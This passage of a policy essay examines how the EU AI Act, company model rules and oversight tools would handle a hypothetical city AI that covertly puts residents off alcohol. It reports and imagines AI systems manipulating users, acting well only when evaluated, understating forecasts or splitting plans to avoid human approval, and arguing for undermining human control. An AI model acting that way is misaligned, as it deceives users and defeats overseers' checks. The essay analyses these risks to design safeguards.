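The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and Article 5 lists the practices it bans outright. The first ban, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, concerns AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025, break this ban into four conditions:

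1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by making them much less able to reach an informed decision. People then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The resulting behaviour causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

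All four conditions must hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. A second ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The Commission reads the second condition broadly. A technique can count as subliminal if people don't notice how it affects the way they form values and opinions. The reordered feed fits that description well. Techniques that people notice but can't resist can also count. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, and the guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate because human feedback rewards it in training. An AI with only the alcohol formula could therefore meet the first three conditions even if nobody in the city planned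 it.

### Manipulation that makes people healthier

The ban would not apply because the fourth condition would not be met, and the guidelines give an almost identical example. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and some of them suffer discomfort and stress as they quit. The European Commission concludes that the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the long-term health benefits outweigh it.

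The same reasoning would apply to heavy drinking. Article 5 would probably allow a feed to secretly play down parties to save lives, but might well prohibit one that used the same technique to play down hangovers and sell beer.

Consent matters elsewhere in the guidelines. A language course may use subliminal techniques if it discloses them and learners freely agree, and psychological treatment that uses them requires explicit consent. But the smoking example doesn't mention consent, and a system that is unlikely to cause significant harm falls outside the ban whether or not anyone agreed to its use.

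An early legal commentary, Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), suggested that the guidelines could be read as permitting unconscious influence for the user's benefit. It also read them as requiring an intention to cause harm. This seems to be a mistake, because under the guidelines neither the provider, the user of the system nor the system has to intend harm.

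The man who loved whisky might argue that losing his desire for it was itself the harm. The ban's wording makes this difficult, because the harm has to follow from what he does under the AI's influence, which is to stop drinking. The guidelines say the ban exists to protect autonomy, but the main harms they list are physical, psychological, financial and economic. He would need to show a harm such as depression that began after he stopped seeing his friends at the pub.

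Withdrawal would make a stronger case. People who drink very heavily and stop suddenly can have seizures, and some die. If the feed led 20,000 drinkers to stop and one in 500 had a seizure, 40 people would suffer serious physical harm. It isn't clear that an authority could weigh that against 200 lives saved, because the only harm weighed in the smoking example is temporary discomfort. But the AI could avoid the problem by getting people to cut down gradually, so the law would only make it manipulate them more carefully.

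The companion chatbot that turns cold is more likely to be banned. The guidelines warn about AI companions that make users emotionally dependent and may drive some of them to suicidal behaviour. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under the second ban, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it can fall under the first. An authority would still have to show that the chatbot's coldness was likely to seriously harm the woman, and its makers could respond that her liver is healthier.

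Article 5 also protects people's behaviour, not their preferences. Franklin and colleagues criticised this in the 2023 draft, because an AI could distort what people want long before it changes their behaviour. They proposed a ban on AI systems that purposefully distort preferences, but the final text still refers to behaviour. Their amendment would have helped against slow campaigns, but it still would not have covered the feed if lawmakers had kept the condition of significant harm.

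Other EU laws may fill part of the gap. The Commission notes that consumer protection law has no threshold of significant harm, but that law deals with businesses and their customers, and the city isn't selling anything. Data protection law looks more promising. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it forbids unfair uses of personal data, including unexpected or misleading ones. An AI needs to know a lot about a man to work out which posts will put him off drink, and he would hardly expect it to use his data that way.

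### Enforcement in late 2026

Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. In early 2026, another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5, and that countries had divided enforcement among many authorities.

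Fines are a weaker deterrent for a city than for a company, because each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined at all. Anyone affected may file a complaint, but a resident who has lost interest in alcohol without knowing why has no reason to file one.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the changes do not help limit preference-shaping. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine banned practices, with harmful manipulation still first. The newest ban covers non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material, and took effect on 2 December, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

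Since 2 August, the Commission has also been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine the companies that make them up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU's AI rules faced their first enforcement test in October, over incidents at AI labs (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

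Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

That description fits the alcohol city better than Article 5 does, because it covers an AI's influence on a whole population. But the Code governs how companies manage the risks of their models. It gives residents no right to refuse a city campaign, and a company could reasonably decide that a fall in heavy drinking is not the harm the Code addresses.

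A Texas law in force since January 2026 is narrower still. Its section on manipulating human behaviour forbids developing or deploying an AI system that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime, so it would not cover an AI that puts people off alcohol.

### What companies tell their models

A company can set rules for how its models influence people, or it can take extra precautions once a model's ability to influence people passes a threshold. Rules on influence apply in every conversation, even if the model is too weak to persuade anyone. A threshold applies to the model as a whole and does not settle what a model below it may say to, for example, someone who drinks.

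Anthropic's rules are of the first type. Under the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset when they find out, it should suspect that it is manipulating them.

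None of this depends on whether the person ends up worse off, so the constitution would rule out the secret feed even if the feed saved 200 lives. But the constitution does allow Claude to write persuasive material on request, so the city could ask Claude for a hundred posts about hangovers and have another program decide who sees them.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. This rule also applies whether or not the steering causes harm, and it would cover an assistant that decided on its own to cure the city's residents of drinking. It applies less clearly when the agenda comes from the council.

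Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets what King describes as an exploratory threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. She defines harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, so a feed that tricked them into healthy ones would fall outside her definition.

Thresholds also depend on measuring a model's influence accurately. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) discusses Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google found that the model tried to manipulate people more than earlier models did, but found no evidence that it succeeded more. The odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5, but the test had too few data points to rule out chance. A model could therefore cross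 a threshold for manipulation without the company being able to tell.

### Which models agree to persuade

Researchers can more easily test whether models refuse to misuse persuasion. In a study published with the research organisation FAR.AI in February 2026, Kowal and colleagues instructed models to persuade a user of a statement the user disagreed with. The topics ranged from whether cake is better than pie to terrorist recruitment. The researchers counted how often each model tried to persuade the user, not whether it would have succeeded.

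| Model | Attempts on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested in 2025 | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Almost every time |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Markedly fewer than Gemini 3 Pro |

The instructions called the exchange a research study and told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade 75% of the time. It tried about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. This setting made no difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Results for Google's models also varied widely between releases, so a city could not assume that an updated model would behave like the one it had tested.

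The results for GPT and Claude show that companies can train models to refuse almost all requests of this type. But refusals depend on the topic, so the results are less reassuring about the alcohol city. In an earlier round of tests, in August 2025, several leading models tried to persuade nearly every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, which are far less respectable requests than persuading people to drink less.

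The test also counts honest and manipulative attempts alike. A model could refuse every request to recruit terrorists and still use shame or misleading cancer statistics to put a man off whisky. To test for that, researchers would have to give models a good cause and examine the methods they choose.

### Disclosure

Another proposal is to make operators disclose when an AI is trying to change what people want. The city would have to put a notice on the feed saying that the feed is meant to reduce drinking. The rule would expose the feed and any other secret programme the city knew about, but not an aim that an AI had picked up in training without anyone noticing, like that of the booking assistant that began to talk users out of travelling.

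A notice might also make people trust the system more. Krook cites growing evidence that labels telling users they are dealing with an AI can do this. A notice about the system's aim might have a different effect, but a drinker who learns that the feed is meant to protect her health could easily become less wary of it. She would learn more from a notice that described the system's method and results, for example that the feed shows her fewer posts about parties and that a fifth of its users have lost interest in drinking since March.

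### Consent and opting out

Requiring consent would rule out the secret feed and the suppressant in the water, whatever their effect on health. The effect of the requirement depends heavily on whether people who do nothing count as consenting. If 10,000 of the city's 50,000 would-be heavy drinkers would sign up for a programme and only 500 would bother to leave one, an opt-in programme reaches 10,000 people and an opt-out programme 49,500. Asking people to opt in is the better test of what they want, though it would save fewer lives.

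Neither arrangement protects people from the effects of changes in other people's desires. Suppose the man who loves whisky refuses to take part, but his friends join and their pub closes for lack of customers. With no one to drink with, he may gradually lose his taste for whisky, even though the AI never sent him a message and his consent form records that he stayed out of the programme.

Consent given at the start can also fail to cover what the AI does later. A woman who agreed to weekly reminders has not agreed to a chatbot that has since learned which memories upset her. The city would need to ask her again whenever the method changed. If the AI adjusted its methods every night, she would soon stop reading the requests.

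### Logs of effects on the population

A log could reveal changes that no individual would notice. The city might survey a random sample of residents every month and record how many want to drink heavily. With 1,000 people in each survey, a fall from 5% to 2.5% would be clearly distinguishable from chance variation. The city would need about 20,000 people in each survey to have a reasonable chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4.5%, even though that fall would mean 5,000 people had lost the desire.

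The survey would not show whether the AI caused the change. Heavy drinking might be going out of fashion, or whisky might have become expensive. To find out, the city would have to compare residents the AI influences with a group it leaves alone, such as the tenth chosen by lot, though they would still hear about the programme from their neighbours.

Averages can also hide changes in individuals. If the AI put 10,000 heavy drinkers off alcohol while its glamorous images of forbidden bars made 10,000 other people want it, the share would stay at 5%. The city could detect this by surveying the same people each time, but that would create a long-term record of their desires, which an AI could use to influence them.

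### Independent audits

Auditors could look for the causes that a survey can't identify. They might inspect the rules that order the feed, or pose as drinkers and see how the AI treats them. They would probably catch the reordered feed, and the companion chatbot too if they talked to it long enough to become regular users.

Manipulation is harder to find when it targets only a few users. Suppose a chatbot manipulated only 2% of its users, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot therapist learned to do. If auditors tested it with 50 randomly invented drinkers, there would be a 36% chance that it manipulated none of them. With 200, the chance would fall to about 2%.

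Another difficulty, mentioned in the Commission's guidelines, is that an AI may learn to recognise an evaluation and behave well until it is over. Auditors could get round this by reading real conversations, though residents might object to strangers reading what they had told a chatbot about their drinking.

Auditors also need a standard to apply. If they found the film about the man who died of liver failure, they would have to decide whether it was manipulative, and philosophers' accounts of manipulation disagree about that. Under Article 5 they might not have to decide, because a film that saves lives is unlikely to cause significant harm. An audit would therefore be more useful if the city had first adopted a rule about methods, like the one in Anthropic's constitution.

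### Human approval of plans that work through desires

The proposal that most directly addresses harm-prevention objectives would require human approval for any plan that works by changing what people want. Somebody first has to identify those plans, and their descriptions won't always help, since the city could describe an anti-drinking campaign as a health information service.

The city could instead forecast the deaths under each plan twice, once with desires free to change and once with desires held at a baseline. Path-specific objectives train the AI using only the second forecast. Officials would compare both forecasts to see how many lives a plan saves by changing what people want.

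If the AI made the forecasts itself, it could get plans approved by underestimating their effect on desires, so a separate team would have to make them. The city would also need to add up the effects of all the plans. If only plans that saved ten or more lives a year by changing desires needed approval, the AI could carry out 20 smaller plans that saved nine each, preventing 180 deaths a year without approval.

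Officials might also approve too readily. A mayor who promised to cut alcohol deaths would be tempted to accept a plan that halved them. Requiring approval makes someone answerable for the decision, which is an advantage over letting an AI act alone. But a mayor can't consent on behalf of the man who loves whisky, so the city would still have to ask him.

The AI could influence people without ever submitting a plan to the mayor. An AI that talks to 50,000 drinkers every night makes many small choices of wording, and it may gradually come to favour wording that makes people ashamed. The city would have to rely on its surveys and auditors to detect this.
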